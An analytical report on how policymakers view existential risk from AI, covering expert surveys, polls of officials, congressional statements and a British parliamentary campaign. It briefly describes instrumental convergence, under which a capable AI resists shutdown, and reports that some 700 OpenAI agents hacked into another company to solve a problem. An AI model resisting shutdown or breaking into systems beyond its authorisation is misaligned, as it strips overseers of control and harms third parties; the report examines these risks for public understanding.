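# AI Existential Risk in Government: What Policymakers Believe and How Tech Leaders' Access Shapes the Agenda

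## What existential risk from AI means and how issues reach a government's agenda

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Developers and academics debated the idea for decades before it entered ordinary politics. Policymakers (elected legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff) now hear about it regularly, often from the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some company leaders and donors have used their access to officials to urge governments to address the risk, while others have used similar access to urge them not to act on it. Whether these efforts changed what governments pay attention to is a political question, but answering it starts with the technical claim that AI could pose such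 a risk.

### The claim, step by step

The argument begins with how capable AI could become. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Many people expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, to follow. Definitions vary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) uses a demanding one, "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such capability does not by itself imply danger, because a very capable system that did what its makers intended would be a powerful tool.

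Giving an AI system the intended goals is hard because developers have to turn what they want into something a training process can optimise, and the result may not match what they want. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers call the task of making the two match the alignment problem. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gives a recent small-scale example in which some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Checking a system's goals is also hard, because good behaviour in a test does not reveal the reasons for it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers whether users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices, and only 20% thought it more likely than not.

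The last step is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no reliable way to regain it. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's final goal, it will usually be better able to achieve it if it keeps running and gathers resources. A capable system may therefore resist shutdown without any malice towards people. David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy. On his account, people could also lose control gradually, without a single dramatic failure.

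A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Progress may stall, engineers may solve alignment, or a loss of control may be serious but recoverable, in which case it would not be existential. Of the eleven traits of AI systems in 2043 that Grace and colleagues asked researchers about, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent rated below an even chance.

Catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes very large harms short of extinction, and much of it concerns deliberate misuse. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, a human is in control throughout. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The study separated "weapons and cyberattacks", where a person has to use the AI to cause harm, from "dangerous capabilities", where the harm could equally come from misalignment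 or accident. The experts gave each of these two risks about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of existential risk. Forecasting tournaments with stricter thresholds, 800 million deaths in one case, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Estimates of the risk officials believe AI poses are equally hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

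Present harms are those that deployed AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, intimate deepfakes and job loss. These harms have victims and have led to court cases, whereas the claim that AI poses an existential risk rests on inference about systems that nobody has built yet.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The best-known version of the claim is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed it. Other signatories include the heads of three leading developers (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and serving politicians such as Ted Lieu of the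 US House of Representatives. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. A post announcing the release, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, noted that Microsoft and Google executives signed but Meta's did not.

The organisers wrote that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show those who were worried how many others agreed. In the announcement, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that a politician can voice without seeming extreme. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments and the industry to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation and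 malicious use.

The sentence was easy to sign because it was short. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so a signatory could favour a licensing law, a treaty, or nothing beyond a company's own testing. The signatures are good evidence that some very prominent people wanted governments to take the subject seriously, but they don't reliably show what AI researchers in general think, since people chose whether to sign.

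### Why surveys of researchers disagree

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The broadest was how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 661 people whose version named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Responses to a version with a 100-year limit had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

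The group collected responses for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the median answer to the broadest question had doubled to 10%, while the mean was 18.3%. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. About one in ten of those invited responded, and the sample probably includes few researchers at frontier companies because their employers publish less than they used to.

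These numbers are less reliable than they look. In 2023, the median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. Chance differences between the groups of respondents may explain part of the gap, but the likelier explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found a bigger anomaly in the same survey's forecasts of progress, which gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116. They warn that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

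In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, said he declined to take part in the survey because many questions came from an "existential-risk perspective" and some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without any account of how it would happen. Others objected to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

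Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She added that people who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the sample. It does not address the complaint about wording, since unworried respondents read the same questions. Dietterich's point about assumptions matters less than it first appears, because the three extinction questions did not ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist. A separate question about long-run effects did, and its median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

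*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that deliberately avoided probabilities. In June and July 2024, the team surveyed researchers who had written AI preprints and kept 4,260 responses. They asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into some fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The team concludes that the prominence of existential risk in media and policy is out of line with what researchers worry about, and that most researchers treat AI as a fairly normal technology.

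A majority of researchers can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance or more while about 3% name it as their chief worry. Everyone who answers a probability question gives a number for one outcome, without having to weigh it against others. When asked for their top worry, people have to choose, and someone who puts 10% on extinction at some unspecified date may worry more about fake videos in this year's election. The probability question also brings up extinction with people who might never have raised it themselves.

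The way O'Donovan and colleagues sorted answers also lowered the London figure. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, though both overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. Because one answer could fall under several categories, the three total at most 8.4%, not far below the leading category. Participation was also low. AI Impacts puts the London response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own 2023 round. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the share of people who started the questionnaire.

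Saeri and colleagues' study is useful here because one panel answered both kinds of question. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest severity rating, yet only 21.6% of the experts put them among their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity and eighth by concern. (The match is imperfect, as experts rated severity only in their own areas.)

A dispute about what AI systems are underlies the numbers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of belief among 111 AI experts. One group sees AI as a tool without drives of its own, which people can control and switch off if it goes wrong. The other expects advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so a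 fair number must have agreed with both. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research, which Field interprets as a gap in their knowledge. An equally plausible explanation is that people who find the premise far-fetched don't read about it. The sample is small, and only a tenth of those invited replied.

An adviser could truthfully tell a minister either that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or 10%, or that about 3% of researchers name it as their main worry. The two statements would leave very different impressions, which is one reason it matters who gets to brief the minister.

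### How an issue gets onto the agenda

Political scientists were studying this kind of influence long before AI. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that some of the most effective power prevents disputes from starting. In their example, a discontented professor resolves to attack a policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent because he fears the consequences or expects no support. The policy's defenders win without a vote, and the minutes show no dispute. Similarly, an AI company can gain as much when Congress never holds a hearing as when a bill fails.

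John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked the opposite question, why an idea's time comes. From interviews with people in and around the US federal government, he concluded that three processes develop largely independently of one another. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis or a striking statistic. Specialists work on policies, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, public mood and pressure groups. When the three come together, a "window" opens briefly, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs push their favoured solution. The 2023 statement fits this scheme only in part, since it described a problem but left others to propose a policy.

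Agenda-setting here means influencing which problems officials attend to and how they define them, rather than influencing the final decision. Kingdon's model is better for describing a success afterwards than for proving who caused it, so it helps to divide the path from a company to a law into four stages.

| Stage | Meaning | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A person can put a case directly to people who hold public power | Meeting registers, witness lists, appointments, lobbying filings |
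| Attention | Officials spend time on the problem | Speeches, hearings, inquiries, new staff posts |
| Belief | Officials think the claim is true, or likely enough to matter | Surveys, interviews, private papers |
| Decision | A government acts, or openly declines to | Laws, orders, budgets, vetoes |

Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. A senator may hold a hearing on extinction from AI because voters ask about it, even if the senator thinks the idea is silly. A minister may be convinced of the risk but have no bill to support. A government may order safety tests because it fears bioweapons, without having a view on whether AI could escape human control.

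Showing that tech leaders' access caused government attention to existential risk requires evidence that the contact came first and that officials took something specific from it, such as a phrase, a threshold or a draft clause. The May 2023 statement on AI risk paired AI with pandemics and nuclear war, a combination distinctive enough to search for in later government texts. A match would still leave doubt about whether officials got the wording from tech leaders, because they could also have read it in a newspaper.

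Ruling out other causes is the hardest part, especially for 2023. Grace and colleagues list several events that preceded their autumn survey, including the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely publicised open letters, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Any of these could have drawn an official's attention before Britain held its AI safety summit that November. Later incidents and shifts in public opinion raise the same difficulty. It helps to ask whether attention was already rising before the meeting, and whether similar officials who had no such meeting became interested at the same time. Even access that passes the test need not amount to regulatory capture, which is policy made to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

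The same test applies when a company or donor wants the risk off the agenda, though there is less evidence to find. Evidence would include a clause that disappears from a draft soon after a documented meeting, or a hearing that a committee chair cancels after a lobbyist's call. The absence of a law is not evidence on its own, because most problems never reach a government's agenda even when nobody tries to keep them off.

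## What surveys show about officials' beliefs

Researchers have rarely asked officials what they think AI could do to humanity. The best evidence comes from two American surveys, one of local elected officials in 2022 and 2023 and one of national security practitioners in 2026. The first did not list extinction among AI's possible effects. In the second, most respondents put the probability of extinction below 1%, although the median estimate of the probability of AI operating outside human control was 33%.

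### Local elected officials, 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls such officials, surveyed one random sample in spring 2022 (524 complete responses) and another in May and June 2023 (504). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

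Officials surveyed in 2023 were much more pessimistic about AI than those surveyed in 2022. CivicPulse asked whether AI would have an overall positive or negative effect on the United States "from now until 2100". In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Most of that rise came from Republicans, whose support increased from 43% to 68%, while support among Democrats increased from 75% to 84%. Because the two samples contain different people, the survey can't show that any individual changed their mind. But the margin of error for random samples of this size is about four points on each figure, so chance does not explain the 20-point rise in negative expectations.

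The officials' answers may have had little to do with extinction. The questionnaire listed 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, from jobs and mental health to the number of wars, but did not include extinction or loss of control. The nearest item was the likelihood of a war between great powers, which 56% expected AI to increase. More expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). About 72% supported regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", but they may have been thinking of problems such as biased hiring tools. Respondents could explain their view of the period to 2100 in their own words, and some may have mentioned extinction there, but the published results cover only the ratings.

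Two other results also suggest that no single new fear explains the pessimism. First, CivicPulse asked a randomly chosen group to think about children born in their community who might still be alive in 2100. If worry about the far future were behind the pessimism, this reminder should have deepened it, but it had no statistically significant effect. Second, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between the waves on any of the 17 specific effects. Modest shifts were hard to detect, however, because each official saw only some of the items and the researchers corrected for testing many questions at once. In their full results, expectations for jobs, incomes and the strength of American democracy all became gloomier. Most likely, officials grew somewhat more pessimistic about most things AI might affect.

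The survey also provides a comparison group of officials without access to tech leaders. Few township supervisors have probably ever met the head of an AI company, yet support for regulation among local officials rose by 18 points in a year. The most plausible cause is ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed, though Hatz and colleagues note that they can't rule out other influences. Meetings with executives therefore can't fully explain why national officials took up the subject in the same months. Those executives could still have influenced local officials through the press. The extinction statement that some of them signed came out while CivicPulse was collecting the second wave of responses.

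Just over half of the officials (52% in the paper's summary and 54% in its main text) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for state or federal policymakers. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, funded the study, which makes it more striking that the questionnaire did not mention extinction.

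### National security practitioners, 2026

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed people much closer to national power for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, collected 111 responses to more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Some 87% of respondents serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Of these, nearly half have worked in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. The survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

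These practitioners expect powerful AI soon. Their median best guess for the arrival of AGI, which the survey defined as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. The two surveys used different definitions and were three years apart, but the security community appears to regard AGI as a realistic prospect.

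Opinions on loss of control varied widely. The median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only about one in eight respondents put the probability below 10%.

The numbers were much lower for outright disaster. About a quarter (26%) gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1%. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, their median answer was 5%. That question covers twice the time and adds a second outcome, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, these results don't suggest that security practitioners are more worried about extinction than AI researchers, and they may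 well be less worried.

If almost everyone answered the questions about loss of control and extinction, more than a third of the sample must have put the first at 10% or higher and the second below 1%. Those answers imply a less than one in ten chance that a loss of control leads to extinction. These respondents may expect people to regain control or to survive without it, or they may have taken "loss of control" to mean something milder. Some 39% of respondents ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats, and several wrote about human oversight weakening as people hand over tasks and lose skills.

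The question format may also have affected the answers. Respondents appear to have entered their own number for loss of control but chosen from ranges for catastrophe and extinction. People who see a list of ranges that starts below 1% infer that very small probabilities are reasonable answers, whereas people given an empty box tend to enter round numbers such as 10% or 50%.

Despite their worries, only 32% of practitioners leaned towards safety over speed in AI development, while 38% wanted an even balance and 29% leaned towards speed. Deliberate misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was the threat most often ranked in the top three (72%), and it can happen without any loss of control over AI. An official in this group could take loss of control seriously and still want the United States to build AI faster, because a rival armed with AI seems the more immediate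 danger.

### From percentages to people

The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes some of these results differently from the full report. It says that 33% of respondents, which would be 37 people, "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The 33% is actually the median probability, which can't be converted into a number of people. Based on the spread of answers, the share who think loss of control is more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, so the release's figure may be close to correct by coincidence.

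The release also describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a condition that does not appear where the report presents the finding. The difference is large, because the looser description would also cover an AI system that escaped control only briefly. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event, saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median of one in three does not support that description.

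Other results can be converted into numbers of respondents. The table assumes that all 111 respondents answered the first three questions. The 40% figure comes from the press release, and the other figures come from the report.

| Answer | Share | People | Margin of error if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 87% | about 97 of 111 | ±6 points |
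| At least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 40% | about 44 of 111 | ±9 points |
| At least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 26% | about 29 of 111 | ±8 points |
| Risk of catastrophe at or above the respondent's own limit | 61% | 34 of 56 | ±13 points |

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people surveyed. For the 40% result, this is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/111), or about 9 percentage points. If IST had surveyed a random sample of national security officials, the true share would probably lie between 31% and 49%.

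IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample was not random. The margin-of-error formula measures only how far a random sample is likely to differ from its population. It does not account for who was invited or who chose to reply. More than 93% of the respondents have engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, which is almost certainly not true of security officials in general.

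An invented example shows how much this could skew the results. Suppose that 42% of officials who work on AI policy would give a catastrophe at least a 5% chance, compared with 14% of other officials. In a sample where 93% work on AI policy, the combined figure would be 40%. If only a fifth of all security officials work on AI policy, the true figure would be about 20%. Recruiting 10,000 people in the same way would reduce the margin of error to one percentage point but would not correct the bias. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue. The results are best read as the opinions of 111 experienced and unusually engaged people, some of whom probably write the briefings that other officials read.

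The 61% figure behind the release's headline claim covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers both on how likely a catastrophe is and on how much risk society should accept in exchange for leadership in AI. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and nine put both in the same range, where the risk could fall on either side of the limit. So fewer than half clearly thought that the risk exceeds what they would tolerate. Among those who answered the question on acceptable risk, 35% set a limit below 1%, and another 24% were too uncertain to set one. A respondent who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and would accept no more than 1% counts toward the 61% but doesn't expect a catastrophe.

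The survey's funder wants governments to take these risks more seriously, and its head of AI and national security called the results a "wake up call" in the press release. A minister would need to read the full report to correct for most of this framing, because the release leaves out the number of respondents behind each percentage and the survey's limitations.

### Dependence on industry for expertise

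IST also asked an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many respondents pointed to a shortage of technical skill inside government, and several linked it to companies' influence. One complained of "dependence on industry voices" and the lack of any independent capacity for evaluation. Another wrote that the gap lets companies shape policy in ways that put profit above the public interest. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive made the risk of regulatory capture a main point of its report on the survey.

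The people making these complaints know the subject, and many have worked alongside the firms. Local officials had simply reported a lack of information, but these respondents said the government has no good way to check what companies say about their own systems, however well informed an individual official may be. Several wanted the government to pay for more research into the limits of AI in security work, and some preferred sharing information with industry to a "Manhattan Project" that would tie the government more closely to a few firms.

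Officials who cannot test a model have to take the developer's word that it is dangerous, or that it is safe enough to buy, and companies could use this dependence to promote either view. Most of the quoted complaints were about overselling. One respondent accused AI companies of claiming that "everything is possible" when their models "fail drastically" in security settings, and another expected them to keep manipulating the definition of AGI to attract investment. Respondents disagreed about how officials misjudge AI. A common view was that the security community underestimates how fast AI is improving, while one person thought its leaders had focused too much on risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many people raised the dependence on industry, and nobody had asked about it specifically. The remarks show that insiders regard company influence as a problem, but they do not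 identify a decision that it changed.

### National legislators and civil servants

Neither survey provides much evidence about national legislators. Of the IST respondents with government experience, about 16 (17%) had worked in or for Congress, a group that combines members, their staff and employees of support agencies such as research services. Hatz and colleagues surveyed no federal officials. Neither study included British MPs, members of the European Parliament or ministers from any country. It is unclear whether anyone has asked a representative sample of a national legislature about extinction.

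Surveys of civil servants tend to cover more practical matters. In August 2025, the consultancy EY asked 200 federal IT decision-makers and influencers about their use of AI in cybersecurity. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers on AI. It asked 690 local officials about the adoption of technologies such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery.

Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys and advised IST on its questions, said at the launch that her organisation had found national security officials very hard to reach. IST promised strict confidentiality and offered each participant $150. A sitting legislator has more to lose than a retired general if an answer leaks, because a 10% probability of human extinction could look foolish to some voters and zero could look complacent to others. Legislators may therefore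 say something different in public from what they would write on an anonymous form.

### How the public compares

The longest series on public awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make more people aware of the risk. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that asks US adults, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The group counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware, but considers "technology" too vague to count. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in the latest wave, after the AI incidents of summer 2026.

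The Observatory cautions that its method is rough, that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% means little by itself. It recruits 300 people through Prolific, a website whose users take part in studies for money, and they may follow technology news more closely than other Americans do. The trend across survey waves is more trustworthy than the level, because comparing waves cancels out any constant bias. Someone who thinks extinction almost impossible can also still list AI as one of three conceivable causes, so the 34% can't be compared with the majority of security practitioners who put the chance of extinction below 1%.

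Between April 2023 and April 2024, the period in which Britain held its AI safety summit, only about one in seven or eight Americans in these samples thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Although the samples don't cover Britain, the figures make it doubtful that public fear of extinction pushed the subject onto governments' agendas that year. Polls that Hatz and colleagues reviewed from the period do show widespread unease about AI, with more people concerned than excited. But politicians could have responded to that unease by focusing on jobs, fraud or surveillance, so the emphasis on extinction probably came from somewhere else. The scientists and company leaders who were then warning about extinction are obvious candidates. By 2026, after the increase in public concern about extinction, voters were a plausible source too.

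## What legislators say and sign in public

Few national legislators have been surveyed, so most evidence of their views comes from what they say in debates and interviews and what they sign. This record includes people who would never fill in a questionnaire, and it shows who said what and when. But it contains only what politicians thought it wise to say, sometimes with a campaigner's help. A member of parliament (MP) who thinks the risk is real may keep quiet because voters ask about other issues, such as hospitals. Public statements are therefore good evidence of which issues have politicians' attention and which opinions they can voice without ridicule, but weaker evidence of what they believe.

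### Scoring the US Congress

An independent analyst tried to assess every member of Congress using two language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and wrote notes with quotations. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they take AGI, how concerned they are about existential risk to humanity and not only to the United States, and how far competition with China drives their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in a member's position and 100 meant that it was the only motive. The analyst plotted the scores against a standard measure of each member's ideology. The project cost about $300. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the results date from that autumn or later, and none of the published quotations mentions the AI incidents of summer 2026.

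The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The analyst listed 21 members, about 4%, who appeared to take AGI seriously, of whom 11 are Democrats or independents and 10 are Republicans. The parties differ more on what follows from AGI. The analyst credited 14 of the 21 with at least some concern about safety, and 10 of those 14 are Democrats or independents. The other seven, six of them Republicans, mostly talk about winning a race. Members of both parties expressed concern about China, but the most conservative were more likely to treat it as the only consideration.

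Some members hold both views. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that perhaps "humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", but added that the race was on regardless. Many of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 likewise worried about loss of control but declined to put safety ahead of speed.

The scores are rough. The analyst warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective and noisy, that politicians change their minds, and that an AI system wrote much of the code. The analyst verified the quotations used in the write-up and looked over some of the scores, which seemed reasonable, but at least one quotation in the underlying data contained a minor error. The labels are also generous. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is quoted as saying only that AI will be among the century's most consequential technologies, which a person could believe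 without expecting AGI. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, counts as somewhat concerned about safety because he fears that "bad guys" will use AI to create pandemics, a worry about misuse rather than loss of control. Stricter labelling would have produced fewer than 20 names.

The count could also understate concern. A web search is more likely to find members who talk a lot, and a member who has heard worrying things in a classified briefing may say nothing in public. It is therefore better to treat the views of the 151 members without quotations as unknown than to assume they are unconcerned.

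The quotations are more informative than the scores because some members explain where their concern comes from. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, pointed out that people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat, and added, "We might want to listen." Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that he could not ignore the danger while thoughtful people such as Geoffrey Hinton worried about it, even if the chance were one in a thousand. Both rely on the standing of those who gave the warning, and neither claims to have worked out the probability. Beyer's remark shows that a legislator can give the risk a very low probability, as most of the security practitioners did, and still want it on the agenda.

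Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Three people are too few to support the analyst's conclusion that those who know the technology fear it, and Beyer may well have enrolled because he was already worried.

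### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

In the United Kingdom, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, has asked legislators to sign a text that contains the word "extinction". It began the effort in September 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the work and is written by García Martínez, the adviser who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, usually with one colleague. She spoke directly to a parliamentarian in 126 of them and only to staff in the other 14. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

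Most of these people knew little about AI. In an earlier report, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) wrote that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly through occasional use of ChatGPT. One staff member told her that it was only good for chicken recipes. Saying "AI poses an extinction risk" herself did not persuade them, because a policy adviser has no authority on the matter. She began instead with the extinction statement of May 2023, handing over the list of signatories and pointing out the heads of the three companies. Parliamentarians would scan the list, and recognising one or two names persuaded them more than any argument did.

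The signatures of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei carried weight in a Scottish backbencher's office without any need for a meeting, a clear example of influence without access. Some parliamentarians suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez would answer that scientists such as Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, gave the same warning, and that some employees had been prepared to give up valuable shares to speak out.

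The most detailed figures on the campaign's results come from lgonza and a co-author, who compared it with eight other British campaigns and concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They disclose that they took their data on the campaign from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their figures are therefore in effect ControlAI's own.

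By 5 May 2026, the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. They made up about 6.4% of Westminster's roughly 1,450 members (650 in the Commons and about 800 in the Lords). Among MPs alone, the share was about 7%. The assessment by lgonza gives a higher figure, 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but it seems to divide all 125 signatories by Westminster's membership alone. Including the 279 members that the devolved legislatures had at the time lowers the share to about 7%.

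The assessment describes ControlAI's campaign as among the quickest in recent British politics. Yet the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI in less time. The People's Pledge did have a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a familiar cause, all of which ControlAI lacked. The assessment also counts from December 2024, whereas García Martínez dates the first requests for support to September.

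### Why half of those briefed signed

The campaign claims that about 48.5% of the politicians it met went on to sign, leaving out anyone who already supported it before the meeting. In May 2025, García Martínez had reported one in three. The two rates imply that later meetings went much better. A third of the first 70 parliamentarians is about 23 people, and 48.5% of 160, the approximate total of meetings, is about 78. If each meeting involved a different politician, 55 of the last 90 must have signed, or about 60%. (Some who heard the case early may only have signed later, which would make the change look sharper than it was.)

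García Martínez's explanation is social proof, the tendency to treat other people's choices as evidence of what is right or safe. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because each risked looking foolish alone. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began to introduce colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Constituents also emailed MPs through an online tool, but lgonza credits those emails with only five to ten signatures. An MP who signs in these conditions may have learned something about AI, or only that signing has become safe. Both matter in politics, but the number of signatures doesn't show which one occurred.

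Selection also inflates the conversion rate. A parliamentarian who spends 45 minutes discussing superintelligence with a stranger is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the email. García Martínez's briefings reached at most about 7% of Westminster, so a rate near one half is very weak evidence of how the remaining members would respond. The signatures are public, but only ControlAI knows how many people it approached and how many refused.

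The statement's wording also allows a legislator to sign it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The first of its three short paragraphs reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads made the 2023 extinction statement, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", which is a strong claim but doesn't mention extinction. The third asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. That promise comes from the Labour manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep their own party's promise.

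A cautious person could therefore sign while thinking extinction very unlikely, so the 125 signatories shouldn't be counted as people who expect a catastrophe. They haven't endorsed a ban either, because the statement asks only for regulation, although ControlAI now argues for prohibiting superintelligence. Early on, staff and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The fact that people did sign is probably the campaign's most solid finding, since it shows the subject is no longer taboo in Parliament.

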